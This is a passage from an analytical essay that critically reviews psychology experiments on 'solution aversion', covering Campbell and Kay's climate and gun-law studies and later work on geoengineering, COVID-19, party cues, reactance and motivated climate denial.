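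Another problem is that Campbell and Kay asked about party at the end, after participants had read the speech, so the speech could have influenced who counted as a Republican. If the regulation speech led four Republicans who accepted the forecast to call themselves Democrats, then including them would raise the number of Republicans who accepted the forecast after that speech from 4 of 18 to 8 of 22, and reduce the gap from 32 points to 18. Few people change party that easily, so any real distortion is probably smaller. Asking about party at the start would also have had a drawback, because it reminds people of their loyalties just before they judge the evidence.

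### Study 3: strong and weak believers in free markets

For the third study, Campbell and Kay recruited 120 participants, all Republicans, and changed the subject to air pollution. Participants read a warning, which Sunstein's column attributes to the American Lung Association, that pollution damages health. Some read it with a regulatory remedy and others with one friendlier to free markets. The researchers also measured each participant's free-market ideology.

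Only the strong believers in free markets took the warning more seriously when it came with the market-friendly remedy. Among Republicans with weaker free-market views, the remedy made no significant difference.

This result weakens some of the doubts about Study 2. If Republicans were just following a rule that their party doesn't worry about the environment, a regulatory proposal should have affected all of them. If optimism explained the effect, it should also have appeared among Republicans regardless of their views on markets. The result also shows that the effect isn't confined to climate change, an issue on which many Americans had made up their minds long before 2014.

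But researchers can't randomly assign people an ideology. Republicans who believe strongly in free markets may also be more loyal to their party or follow politics more closely. A less attentive Republican may not recognise a regulatory proposal as something Democrats want, but a man who reads political news every day will. He could then doubt the warning because he associates the proposal with Democrats, and he would still appear in the data as a strong believer in free markets.

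The comparison is also imprecise. Suppose 60 people read each remedy, and half of each group believe strongly in free markets. The estimated difference in the effect between strong and weak believers would have twice the standard error of the estimated overall effect. With 120 participants, it would be about as precise as a simple comparison of two remedies with 30 participants in total.

### Study 4: gun laws and home intruders

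If solution aversion is a general human tendency, it should affect liberals too. Study 4 tested this on 198 people, although Duke University's statement gives the largest experimental sample as 188. The problem was violence by home intruders. According to the Bangor Daily News column, some participants read that gun control would reduce this violence and others that gun control would increase it. The second claim makes looser gun laws the remedy.

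Supporters of gun control rated the problem less severe when the remedy was looser gun laws than when it was gun control. Their average ratings were −0.55 and 0.21, with higher numbers meaning a more severe problem. Gun-rights supporters showed the opposite pattern, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The gap among gun-control supporters is 0.76 points, nearly a full standard deviation. We don't know exactly how many of them took part, but even with only 20 per article, the 95% interval would run from about 0.27 to 1.25. This result is statistically more convincing than the effect on Republicans' belief in the climate forecast in Study 2, which gets most of the attention.

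When the remedy was gun control, its supporters and opponents gave similar ratings, 0.21 and 0.07. They disagreed much more when the remedy was looser gun laws. A researcher who had used only the article proposing looser gun laws might have concluded that gun-control supporters don't take crime seriously.

Unfortunately, the articles themselves implied different levels of danger. If gun control would reduce violence by intruders, a reader in a state with loose gun laws is exposed to violence that stricter laws would prevent. Whatever she thinks of guns, she could reasonably worry less after reading that gun control would increase this violence, because her state's current laws would then already be protecting her.

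This can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that gun-rights supporters would also have worried less after the article favouring looser laws, and if anything they worried more. A more troublesome possibility is that each side found one article hard to believe. Someone convinced that guns make homes more dangerous will think an article claiming the opposite is unreliable, and may then distrust the rest of it, including its account of how bad the violence is. This kind of source inference would affect the two sides in opposite directions.

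The weak result among gun-rights supporters may still fit the hypothesis. Protection from violent intruders is one of the most common reasons people give for keeping a gun at home, so gun-rights supporters may want to think the danger is serious whichever remedy they read about. An article favouring gun control would then do little to change their view of it. Campbell and Kay's data can't confirm this explanation.

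### Alternative explanations and the authors' replies

Study 2 is fairly good evidence for Campbell and Kay's view that skeptics fear the remedies more than the warming itself, since the forecast of 3.2 degrees is equally frightening whichever speech comes with it. But fear of the warming could still matter, because people may find a frightening forecast easier to face when the plan for dealing with it sounds achievable.

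In Study 4, people with a liberal position were the ones who doubted the risk. Campbell and Kay use this result to answer the claim that conservatives are simply more hostile to science. Duke University's statement quotes Campbell as saying that people deny facts that threaten their ideologies, "left, right or center", but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one experiment on liberals about one issue. The study shows that the effect isn't unique to conservatives. It can't show that liberals are equally prone to it, because nobody knows whether looser gun laws bother a liberal as much as emissions rules bother a conservative.

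The paper also discusses system justification, the theory that people are motivated to defend the society they live in. This could explain Study 2, because emissions rules would change how the economy works, while a plan to profit from green technology mostly wouldn't. It fits Study 4 less well. Americans who want stricter gun laws want to change the existing system, so a wish to defend that system doesn't obviously explain why they played down the danger from intruders.

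Another objection is that people could accept the problem and reject the remedy. Campbell and Kay reply that people prefer their beliefs to support one another. According to a passage quoted on NeuroLogica Blog, people usually shape their factual beliefs to be "largely consistent with their moral beliefs", which spares them a dilemma. This is plausible, but it explains only why someone might deny the problem. Someone can also consistently believe that the problem is real and that the proposed law would make it worse, and many people hold such views.

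Campbell and Kay acknowledged that other factors influence how people see the policy implications of science, and that larger samples and more specific methods would clarify the results. Kafka and colleagues have since run four more experiments. Kahan told VICE News that the 2014 paper was "a very solid piece of research" but that researchers now needed to find out which laboratory effects also occur in the real world. Outside the laboratory, people seldom hear a forecast for the first time together with a single remedy. Most Americans had heard about global warming many times before 2014, usually from politicians they already liked or disliked, so a short speech about green technology would be only one of many influences on their beliefs.

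## Later experiments on climate engineering, the pandemic and scientists who advocate

People who oppose regulation may still accept some remedies for climate change. Climate engineering, also called geoengineering, would remove carbon dioxide from the air or reflect some sunlight back into space, and it would restrict industry much less than limits on emissions do. If solution aversion explains climate skepticism, people who resent environmental rules should become more willing to believe climate scientists after hearing about climate engineering. Several groups of researchers have tested this prediction with far more participants than Campbell and Kay had.

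### One climate study, two remedies

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 English people in the summer of 2011, three years before Campbell and Kay's paper. They dropped 171 people who finished in under six minutes, which left 2,829. They describe the experiment in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, and published the final version of that paper as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015).

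Participants first read one of three newspaper stories. In the first, a fictional group of geophysicists demanded a lower limit on carbon dioxide than the United Nations had approved. In the second, the same group called for investment in climate engineering instead of stricter limits. The control group read about a town that makes property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same extract from a scientific article that the researchers had assembled from real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, so the world would face risks for well over 1,000 years even if emissions stopped today.

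This design avoids one problem with Campbell and Kay's experiments. The scientific article contained no remedy, and both climate stories explained that the geophysicists had no connection with the people who did the study. So a reader who thought the geophysicists would want regulation anyway had little reason to hold that against the study. Some readers may believe, though, that all climate scientists want the same policies.

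The researchers asked two sets of questions, and only the second measured belief in the risk. The first set covered how convincing the study was, whether its authors were biased, whether computer models can predict the climate, and whether policymakers should wait for more research. The second covered whether temperatures are rising, whether humans are the cause, whether the consequences will be bad unless somebody acts, and how great a risk climate change poses.

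As in the 2007 newspaper experiment, the researchers examined people's values, comparing hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and think society should put collective welfare ahead of individual choice. The table shows how far apart the two groups were, in standard deviations. It compares a person one standard deviation above average in both hierarchy and individualism with a person one standard deviation below average in both. The figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Kahan and colleagues report.

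| Gap between the two groups | Traffic-light story | Emissions story | Climate-engineering story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the study, both countries | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Rating of the study, United States | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the study, England | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Belief in climate risk, both countries | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

In the two countries combined, the gap over the study was about 30% smaller after the climate-engineering story than after the emissions story, a statistically significant difference. But Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that polarization after the climate-engineering story was comparable to the control group's. The emissions story seems to have increased polarization, though it is less clear that the climate-engineering story reduced it.

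The two groups' ratings also moved toward each other by similar amounts. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations higher after the climate-engineering story than after the emissions story, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. Solution aversion can explain both changes if egalitarians dislike climate engineering, and so can solution attraction if they like emissions limits enough to rate any study that supports them generously. But the average rating was nearly the same in all three experimental groups, so a campaigner who wants more people to trust climate science would have gained nothing overall from the climate-engineering story.

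The results for risk belief are worse for the hypothesis. The same regression coefficients imply that a typical hierarchical individualist believed in climate risk 0.02 standard deviations more after the emissions story than after the traffic-light story. That estimate could be off by about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, but it gives no sign that an unwelcome remedy lowered risk belief, whereas the antipollution story in the 2007 experiment did lower it. The climate-engineering story raised risk belief by about 0.12 standard deviations for both a typical hierarchical individualist and a typical egalitarian communitarian.

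So the remedy affected what people thought of one piece of evidence much more than what they thought about the climate. Kahan and colleagues had expected this, since their participants already held strong views that a single article was unlikely to change. People can also easily dismiss a study they have only just heard of without becoming any more or less worried about the climate.

The stories differed in their pictures as well as their remedies. The emissions story had pictures of smokestacks and of Indian women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner. The climate-engineering story had drawings of machines removing carbon from the air in a mountain wilderness and of a vessel spraying clouds. The researchers chose the pictures deliberately, because their theory is about what a risk means to people's social groups, and pictures help to convey that. But the pictures complicate a test of solution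 aversion, because a hierarchical individualist who disliked the emissions story may have been reacting to protesters rather than to a limit on carbon dioxide.

### Was the remedy realistic?

Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the participants read about a technology that doesn't exist. Kahan and colleagues call climate engineering a "supplement" to restricting emissions in their abstract, but the newspaper story presented it as a replacement. The fictional scientists in the story described limiting emissions as wasteful and futile, promised that climate engineering would spare consumers and businesses the heavy costs of regulation, and expressed no doubt that it would work.

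Real climate engineering has less to offer an opponent of regulation. Skuce cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate that capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 per tonne, much more than people usually expect to pay for cutting emissions. The money would probably have to come from a price on carbon or from taxes. Reflecting sunlight is far cheaper, but governments would have to agree on how much to cool the planet and how to compensate countries that lose by it. Skuce suspects that hierarchical individualists would have been less keen if they had known this. In a Brookings poll he cites, people who thought global warming wasn't happening overwhelmingly agreed that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good.

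One of Skuce's readers replied that the researchers had to make up an attractive remedy to study the question. This is a good defence of the experiment as psychology, because testing whether disliking a remedy affects belief requires a comparison with a remedy people like, even if nobody could build it. The objection is much stronger against the practical advice. Kahan and colleagues recommend showing people of every outlook a solution that suits them, but a scientist who did this with an honest description of climate engineering might not get the same result.

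The wording also makes the psychological result harder to interpret. When a scientist says that emissions limits are futile, people who have always opposed such limits may think better of climate science because a scientist agrees with them, even if they don't care about climate engineering. The emissions story, by contrast, gave participants who knew enough about the climate a good reason to distrust it. Skuce noticed that it included a demand for a carbon dioxide concentration of 175 parts per million, presumably a misprint, which would return the planet to the depths of an ice age.

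### Shorter and more balanced descriptions

Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, gave a nationally representative sample of British people a brief introduction to reflecting sunlight. Fairbrother then compared their willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy and their trust in climate science with those of people who hadn't heard about the technology. For most people the introduction made no difference to either. But among political conservatives who answered the tax question first, those who had heard about the technology trusted climate science more.

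Solution aversion offers a simple explanation. The tax question reminds conservatives that accepting climate science might mean higher taxes, so they are relieved to hear of another remedy. Conservatives who answered the trust question first may not have been thinking about taxes, so another remedy would have brought no relief.

However, this result comes from one political group and one order of questions. If a researcher compared four political groups under two question orders, and the introduction had no effect on anyone, the chance of at least one of the eight comparisons passing the usual 5% threshold would still be about a third (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). Luck is a less likely explanation here because the result appeared where the theory predicted, but Fairbrother claims only "partial support" for the idea that conservatives distrust climate science because they are averse to regulation. Trust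 in climate science is also not quite the same as belief in the risk.

Skuce complained in 2015 that nobody had measured how people react to realistic information about climate engineering. An American experiment in April 2024 came closer to measuring this. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and surveyed 2,509 people, all of whom first read how carbon emissions warm the planet. Participants then read a message about the need to cut emissions, a balanced description of the risks and benefits of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, both, or neither. Later, about 70% of those who had read the description recognized the technique as one that some experts consider promising, compared with about 20% of the others, so most people had taken it in.

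The researchers measured worry by asking how much global warming would affect participants personally and how much it would harm future generations. On average, people who read the description were 0.036 standard deviations more worried than people who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The increase was statistically significant only for people who read the description without the message about cutting emissions.

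Worry may have risen because the technology sounded frightening. People who read about it became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts (by 0.14 standard deviations). They also agreed more that failing to cut emissions now would probably mean using unproven technologies with harmful consequences later (by 0.20 standard deviations). This is almost the reverse of solution aversion, since an unpleasant remedy was associated with slightly more concern about the problem.

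It makes sense if people treat the remedy as evidence of how bad the problem is. Sunstein's patient might doubt the diagnosis on hearing how grueling the treatment is, but might also conclude that the illness must be serious. If scientists are thinking about spraying acid into the stratosphere, they are presumably very worried. An extreme remedy could therefore make some people believe in the risk more and others less, and averaging their responses would hide both effects.

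The published results don't show whether the effect on worry depended on ideology. The researchers did compare how people with different levels of initial concern about warming changed their support for policies such as a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. Reading about the technology had no significant effect on support overall. It increased support by about 0.12 standard deviations among people with little or no initial concern, but the difference between the effect on them and the effect on everyone else narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

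Other large experiments on climate engineering are sometimes relevant to the same debate but didn't measure belief in the risk. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut emissions among 2,284 Americans. An experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users measured whether messages about climate engineering led them to engage with an environmental charity. Both mainly tested whether hearing about climate engineering makes people less willing to cut emissions, and neither found much effect.

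### COVID-19

A pandemic is in some ways a better subject than climate change for an experiment on solution aversion, because the danger is immediate and people in 2020 had not spent decades forming opinions about it. *Not My Pandemic* recruited 611 Americans in September 2020, about half from a pool of Republicans and half from a pool of Democrats, and kept the 438 who completed the survey and passed the attention checks.

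The researchers asked about ideology and support for free markets at the start, so the treatment couldn't affect who counted as a conservative, as it could in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. Participants then watched one of two 60-second videos, one about the importance of strict government policies in controlling the virus and the other about the importance of market competition. Neither video mentioned a specific measure such as masks, and both ended with the same scientific forecast, that 280,000 Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases, on a scale from 200,000 to 600,000.

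Conservatives and people who strongly supported free markets gave lower estimates after the government video than after the market video. The estimates of liberals and of people with weaker free-market views didn't differ significantly between the videos. This pattern resembles what Campbell and Kay found in Republicans, though the subject and the researchers were different.

But the two results come from different questions. Conservatism affected estimates of how many would die if people followed the guidelines, while free-market ideology affected estimates of how many would die if they didn't. The hypothesis doesn't predict this split, and the researchers describe their predictions as only partly supported.

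The two questions also differ in how well they measure belief in the risk. If everyone follows the guidelines, the number of deaths depends partly on how dangerous the virus is and partly on how well the guidelines work. A conservative who watches the government video and then estimates that 250,000 people will die if everyone follows the guidelines may be playing down the virus, or the video may have convinced him that the guidelines are very effective. The estimate for people ignoring the guidelines doesn't have this ambiguity, so the result for free-market ideology is better evidence for solution aversion.

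Like Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, this one showed every group a remedy, so the gap could have come from either video. It also can't show how much solution aversion adds to the effect of party cues, because the researchers didn't vary the cues. President Trump and other Republicans had publicly played down the virus for months, and praise for strict government policies may have reminded conservatives of their leaders' position.

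The pandemic forecast was for the end of a year with less than four months left, so the outcome would soon be known. If the researchers had also asked for a single estimate of the total, they could have paid participants for accuracy, which would have helped to show whether conservatives believed their low estimates or were expressing their opinion of lockdowns.

Liberals who watched the market video were less supportive of emergency authorization, which lets the Food and Drug Administration allow the use of a vaccine before full approval. The researchers suggest that liberals may have seen this as a relaxation of government control, or that the political argument over vaccine approval may have made them distrust the process and the video increased their distrust. Both explanations concern liberals' judgment of a remedy. Their estimates of the death toll didn't fall, so the experiment doesn't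 show that liberals doubt a danger when they dislike the proposed response. Campbell and Kay's experiment on gun laws remains the better evidence that they do.

### Scientists who recommend a policy

Source inference depends on people trusting a speaker less once they know what the speaker wants. Many scientists avoid talking about policy because they expect this loss of trust. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested for it in 2,453 Americans.

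Participants read part of a newspaper opinion piece by a fictional scientist, Dr. Wilson, about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version, Wilson only described the danger. In another, Wilson also recommended an uncontroversial remedy, and in a third, a controversial one. For flu, the uncontroversial remedy was a law to put up hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. For severe weather, the remedies were weather alerts and restrictions on building near the coast, respectively. A separate group of 202 people had confirmed beforehand that the remedies differed in controversy as intended.

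Participants then rated Wilson's expertise, honesty, concern for society and similar qualities from 1 to 8. The average rating was 5.77. The table shows how the rating changed when Wilson recommended each kind of remedy instead of only describing the danger. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Topic | Uncontroversial remedy | Controversial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
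| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |

Only advocating compulsory flu shots damaged Wilson's credibility. Advocating restrictions on coastal building improved it, although participants considered that proposal controversial too. Beall and colleagues think this may be because a vaccination law would apply to everyone, while few people own coastal property or expect to. If so, the effect on credibility depends on how much the remedy would burden the reader, as we would expect from solution aversion.

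For climate change, a controversial proposal had almost no effect on Wilson's average credibility. Each group had only about 200 people, so the true effect could be a loss or a gain of around a quarter of a point. The finding still counts against the common view that scientists who recommend climate policies lose the public's trust. The researchers also found that differences by political ideology didn't explain the results, so it's unlikely that Wilson's credibility fell among conservatives and rose among liberals, leaving the average unchanged.

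That fits poorly with the idea that conservatives distrust climate scientists because of the policies they recommend. It is less of a problem for solution aversion in general, because left-right ideology may be a poor predictor of who disliked compulsory flu shots in 2015. It would have been better to ask participants, before they read about Wilson, how much they disliked the remedy.

The participants also said what they thought Wilson's motives were. They were more likely to think that Wilson aimed to persuade people whenever Wilson recommended a remedy of either kind. For flu and climate change, people who saw an intention to persuade rated Wilson as somewhat more credible, and for the other two topics the relationship was not significant. The belief that Wilson wanted to serve the public was much more strongly related to credibility. After Wilson proposed compulsory flu shots, participants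 were less likely to believe this and more likely to think that Wilson's political views were involved.

So people may accept that a scientist is campaigning if they think it is for the public's benefit. This fits the earlier example of the activist who wants to license technology companies. The activist's wish for a remedy is a reason to discount the warnings only if it leads the activist to raise false alarms, so a listener who thinks the activist is honest and public-spirited has little reason to discount them. But the evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on remedies, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign beliefs about Wilson's motives. People who already found Wilson credible may have assumed that those motives were good.

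Beall and colleagues didn't report whether people became less worried about flu after reading about compulsory shots. A reader can think Wilson is a worse scientist for recommending the shots and still be just as afraid of catching flu.

### Advice about personal behaviour

Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, did measure belief in the danger. They showed 1,915 Americans messages about climate change, some recommending voluntary changes in behaviour and others recommending new laws. They attributed some messages to a climate scientist and gave no specific source for others. Recommendations to change behaviour made people less likely to believe that climate change is speeding up, less trusting of climate scientists, and less willing to cut their own emissions or support candidates who favour climate action.

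Solution aversion predicts effects like the fall in belief about the speed of climate change, but the remedy that produced it is surprising. If climate remedies backfire because they offend supporters of free markets, laws should do the most harm and voluntary changes the least. Yet the harmful effects that Palm and colleagues report in their abstract all followed advice about behaviour. People may dislike a remedy because of what they would have to give up, and someone who loves driving can be as averse to advice about taking the bus as a free-market economist is to a carbon tax.

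Source inference doesn't explain the results very well. The effects were the same whether the advice came from a climate scientist or an unnamed source, although readers could have been suspicious of both.

Another explanation is reactance. *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, by Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, describes it as a state that arises when people feel a threat to their freedom to think or act. They resist a message in order to feel free again, and may do so even if they have no objection to the behaviour itself. For example, a teenager who was about to tidy his room may refuse once a parent tells him to. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* describes a 2026 German experiment by Bilfinger and others that compared appeals to change one's own behaviour with appeals to support political measures. People felt the personal appeals as a greater threat to their autonomy.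 They responded with anger and counterarguments, and they rated both scientists and activists lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence.

People may reject a warning because they resent being pressured (reactance) or because they dislike the proposed remedy (solution aversion). To separate these causes, an experimenter can keep the remedy the same and change how forcefully the message tells people to adopt it. Bilfinger and colleagues used this kind of design with 623 people, varying how controlling the language was in an article about transport. If only the forceful version lowers belief in the danger, dislike of the remedy can't be the whole cause, because both versions propose the same remedy. The experiment by Palm and colleagues doesn't separate the two causes, since people who heard no recommendation encountered neither the pressure nor the unwelcome remedy.

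### How large an effect to expect

Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments with a total of 76,033 participants. They included only experiments with a control group that received no climate message. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the treatment and control group means, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

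Across the 69 experiments that tested messages meant to increase concern about climate change, the average effect was 0.08 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.10). With an effect of that size, about 3 people in 100 would switch from rejecting a climate forecast to accepting it. Messages meant to create doubt, through misinformation or skeptical arguments, had a stronger average effect of −0.29, although this estimate comes from only 14 experiments.

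The concerned messages had an effect of 0.09 for liberals and moderates and 0.07 for conservatives, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is a little surprising if conservatives reject climate warnings because they associate them with regulation, since the typical message wasn't designed to reassure them about regulation. Rode and colleagues caution that some kinds of message may work especially well or badly on one side, and that they had too few experiments of each kind to find out. For example, only four experiments were about the economy, and the researchers couldn't separate messages in favour of market remedies from messages about economic harm.

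The effect depended more on which attitude was measured. It averaged 0.12 on belief that climate change is happening and 0.11 on its perceived risk, but only 0.01 on support for climate policy. So people could become slightly more convinced of the danger without supporting the remedies any more. Motivated disbelief occurs only if people find it hard to accept a danger while rejecting the policy that goes with it, and on average the participants in these experiments don't seem to have found that hard. The effects are tiny, though, and the people who most dislike climate policy could still differ from the average.

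Campbell and Kay's effects look very large by comparison. In their climate experiment, the odds that a Republican accepted the forecast were 12 to 10 with green technology and 4 to 14 with regulation, an odds ratio of 4.2. Multiplying the natural logarithm of this ratio by √3/π, a standard conversion, gives a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, ten times the average effect in the meta-analysis. Rode and colleagues also calculated that the effect of a new message would probably fall between −0.04 and 0.19.

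The comparison is somewhat unfair to Campbell and Kay. They compared two remedies with each other, and if one lowers belief while the other raises it, the gap between them will be larger than either effect. Their climate experiment couldn't have qualified for the meta-analysis because it had no control group.

The experiment by Kahan and colleagues is a fairer benchmark, since it also compared a regulatory remedy with a more welcome one. Among hierarchical individualists, the people most likely to object to regulation, ratings of the study differed between the two remedies by 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.33. On a question like Campbell and Kay's, where roughly 40% of people accept the forecast, 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points, and the top of the interval to about 13. This is only a rough guide, because rating a study is different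 from forecasting the temperature, and hierarchical individualists are not the same group as Republicans. But if the true gap is about 7 points, researchers would need roughly 760 Republicans for each remedy to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Campbell and Kay had 40 in all.

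## Experiments that test rival explanations

If a regulatory remedy lowers conservatives' belief in a danger, even by 7 percentage points, researchers can look for the cause by keeping the remedy the same and changing something else, such as which party proposes it or whether people earn money for accurate answers. Several groups have done this, but mostly to answer other questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about solution aversion.

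### The same policy from a different party

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes an experiment on 1,056 Americans in 2014. Participants first said how far they agreed that climate change is happening, that humans are largely responsible, that it threatens people, and that cutting emissions would reduce it. They then read about one of two policies that put a price on carbon emissions, either cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and firms trade permits, or a carbon tax whose revenue pays for cuts in other taxes. Some read that Democrats in the House of Representatives had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the rest read the reverse.

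The table shows average support for the two policies combined, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Participants | Democrats proposed it | Republicans proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Gap between them | 1.52 | 0.18 |

Changing the sponsor removed almost nine-tenths of the gap, much more than changing the policy did. Participants liked the carbon tax somewhat more than cap-and-trade (0.89 against 0.56), but Republicans' preference for it was no stronger than Democrats'. This is hard to explain by solution aversion, because cap-and-trade means mandatory limits and complicated rules, while some conservatives had promoted the tax because it wouldn't enlarge the government. A defender of solution aversion could reply that both policies make fuel more expensive, so a believer in free markets had little reason to prefer either. Campbell and Kay's plan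 for profiting from green technology was a much more welcome alternative.

The result matches the party-cue prediction that opinion follows the label when the remedy stays the same. But the label changed support for a policy. It couldn't affect participants' stated belief in the risk, because they had already answered the questions about climate change.

The result also complicates the earlier prediction that, under motivated disbelief, a new party label would leave belief in the risk unchanged. That prediction assumed that people dislike a remedy equally whoever proposes it, but these participants didn't. If disliking a remedy lowers belief in a risk, a label that makes people dislike the remedy more should lower belief too. A party cue could therefore act through solution aversion. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to vary both the label and the policy, then measure belief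 in the risk and test whether the policy affects it when the label stays the same.

Party cues can also affect belief when no one has proposed a remedy. Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman, recalled dismissing climate change as "hooey" in the 1990s without looking into the science. "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it," he said.

### Republicans who believed in the problem and opposed the policy

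About 70% of the Republicans in the 2014 experiment accepted climate change, meaning their average agreement with the four statements was above the midpoint. Republicans opposed the policy more often when Democrats proposed it (82 of 212, or 39%) than when Republicans proposed it (46 of 221, or 21%).

These numbers set a minimum for how many Republicans accepted the problem but rejected the remedy. If random assignment spread the doubters evenly, about 64 of the 212 who read about a Democratic proposal didn't accept climate change. Even if all 64 were among the policy's 82 opponents, the other 18 accepted climate change. The real number is probably higher, since some doubters will have been neutral or in favour. Among the 221 who read about a Republican proposal, about 66 didn't accept climate change but only 46 people opposed the policy, so at least 20 doubters didn't oppose it.

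Campbell and Kay argue that people prefer their factual beliefs to fit their values, and so deny a problem instead of just rejecting its remedy. Some Republicans evidently felt no need to deny the problem, but solution aversion can still be true of others.

Belief in climate change was correlated with support for the policy. Each additional point of belief was associated with an average of 0.69 more points of support among Republicans and 0.50 among Democrats. In *Reply to Weber (2018)*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) acknowledge that causation could run in the opposite direction from the usual reading. Opposition to climate policies may reduce belief in climate change, and they name solution aversion as the theory of this effect.

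The experiment asked about belief before it presented the policy, so only opposition that people already felt could have lowered their answers. A defender of solution aversion could accept this, because most Americans in 2014 had long known what kind of remedies climate campaigners wanted. But every rival explanation also predicts a correlation between existing opposition and lower belief.

Participants also overestimated how partisan other people are. They guessed that the average Republican would rate a Democratic proposal at −0.82, when the true average was −0.07. In a mediation analysis, people's beliefs about what others in their party would say largely accounted for the party label's effect on their own support. As with Campbell and Kay's first study, the analysis can't rule out that people projected their own opinion onto their party. If the researchers are right, though, some Republicans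 opposed the policy because they expected opposition from other Republicans that mostly didn't exist.

### An excuse for keeping $20

Motivated disbelief requires people to distort a belief when the truth is inconvenient. Stoetzer and Zimmermann tried to create such a situation with 4,000 American adults in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (2024). The journal accepted their plan before they collected any data.

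In the main comparison, 800 people could let a $20 donation go to a climate charity or take the money for themselves. Another 799 chose which of two climate charities would get the $20, so they had nothing to excuse. Everyone then answered a surprise question about how many climate scientists in every hundred doubt that humans caused most of the recent warming. The researchers expected higher guesses from the group that could take the money, because people who took it could feel better about doing so by deciding that many scientists have doubts.

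About 41% took the money. The average guess was 33.3 in the group that could keep the $20 and 35.6 in the other group. This small difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected, and it could be due to chance (95% interval −5.3 to 0.8).

Stoetzer and Zimmermann also gave other participants a choice between a video that followed climate science and one that disputed it. About half chose the video that disputed it, whether or not they had been able to keep the $20. People who knew about the videos while deciding on the donation were not significantly more likely to keep the money than those who didn't (44% against 41%).

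If only the people who took the money bent their beliefs, the experiment could have missed only a small amount of self-deception. The top of the interval, 0.8 scientists averaged over the whole group, would then mean a shift of about 2 scientists in 100 among the 41% who took it (0.84/0.41). However, people who gave up $20 for the climate may have lowered their guesses because they wanted to think the cause was sound. If they lowered them by 6 on average, the results would fit a rise of about 3 among the takers. An unplanned analysis gives some support to this idea, since the median guess was 5 lower in the group that could take the money.

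The temptation to take the $20 was also weaker than it sounds. A computer selected one participant in ten for extra payment, then carried out either the donation decision or the payment for the guess. Taking the $20 was therefore worth $1 on average, and people may not need much of an excuse to take that amount.

This experiment counts against motivated disbelief on the question of whose belief changes, but the motive it created was personal, whereas solution aversion is about people who object to a policy on ideological grounds. Someone who keeps $20 already has what he wanted and has no reason to fear that a belief in warming will lead to more government. The question was also about what scientists think, not how dangerous warming is.

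Defenders of solution aversion can reasonably dismiss the $20 experiment because its motive was personal. But it is then hard for them to claim support from Palm and colleagues, who found that advice about personal behaviour lowered belief that climate change is speeding up.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest two explanations for their result: people may think that harming the climate is socially acceptable and so need no excuse, or loyalty to a group may matter more to them than feeling good about their own conduct. IZA's *What motivates climate change denial?* (2024) describes the second idea as some people partly defining themselves by not believing in climate change. In the group that chose between charities, Republicans guessed 13 scientists higher than Democrats did, although the researchers offered up to $4 for accuracy. Because of the lottery, however, a perfect guess was worth only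 about 20 cents on average. The gap fits the identity explanation, but it also fits the simpler possibility that Republicans and Democrats had heard different things about what scientists think.

### Giving people a goal

People reading about climate change may want to get the facts right, agree with their party or defend their values. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, a 2026 review by Bayes, Druckman and Molden, attributes polarization over climate change to people putting partisan positions ahead of accurate information. This explanation treats party loyalty as the main motive and doesn't require a dislike of regulation.

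Experimenters can test such claims by giving people a goal. In experiments on 3,364 people, reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) offered some participants a small payment for telling true news from false. This reduced the partisan divide in belief by about 30%, mainly because participants' acceptance of true news that was unwelcome to their side rose by 0.47 standard deviations. Without payment, feedback on accuracy and a reminder that other people value it produced an increase of 0.29 standard deviations.

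Other participants could earn money by identifying articles their political side would like. They became worse at telling true articles from false ones, and more willing to share news that suited their side, whether or not it was true. So thinking about what their group wants to hear can make people less accurate, as the party-cue explanation requires.

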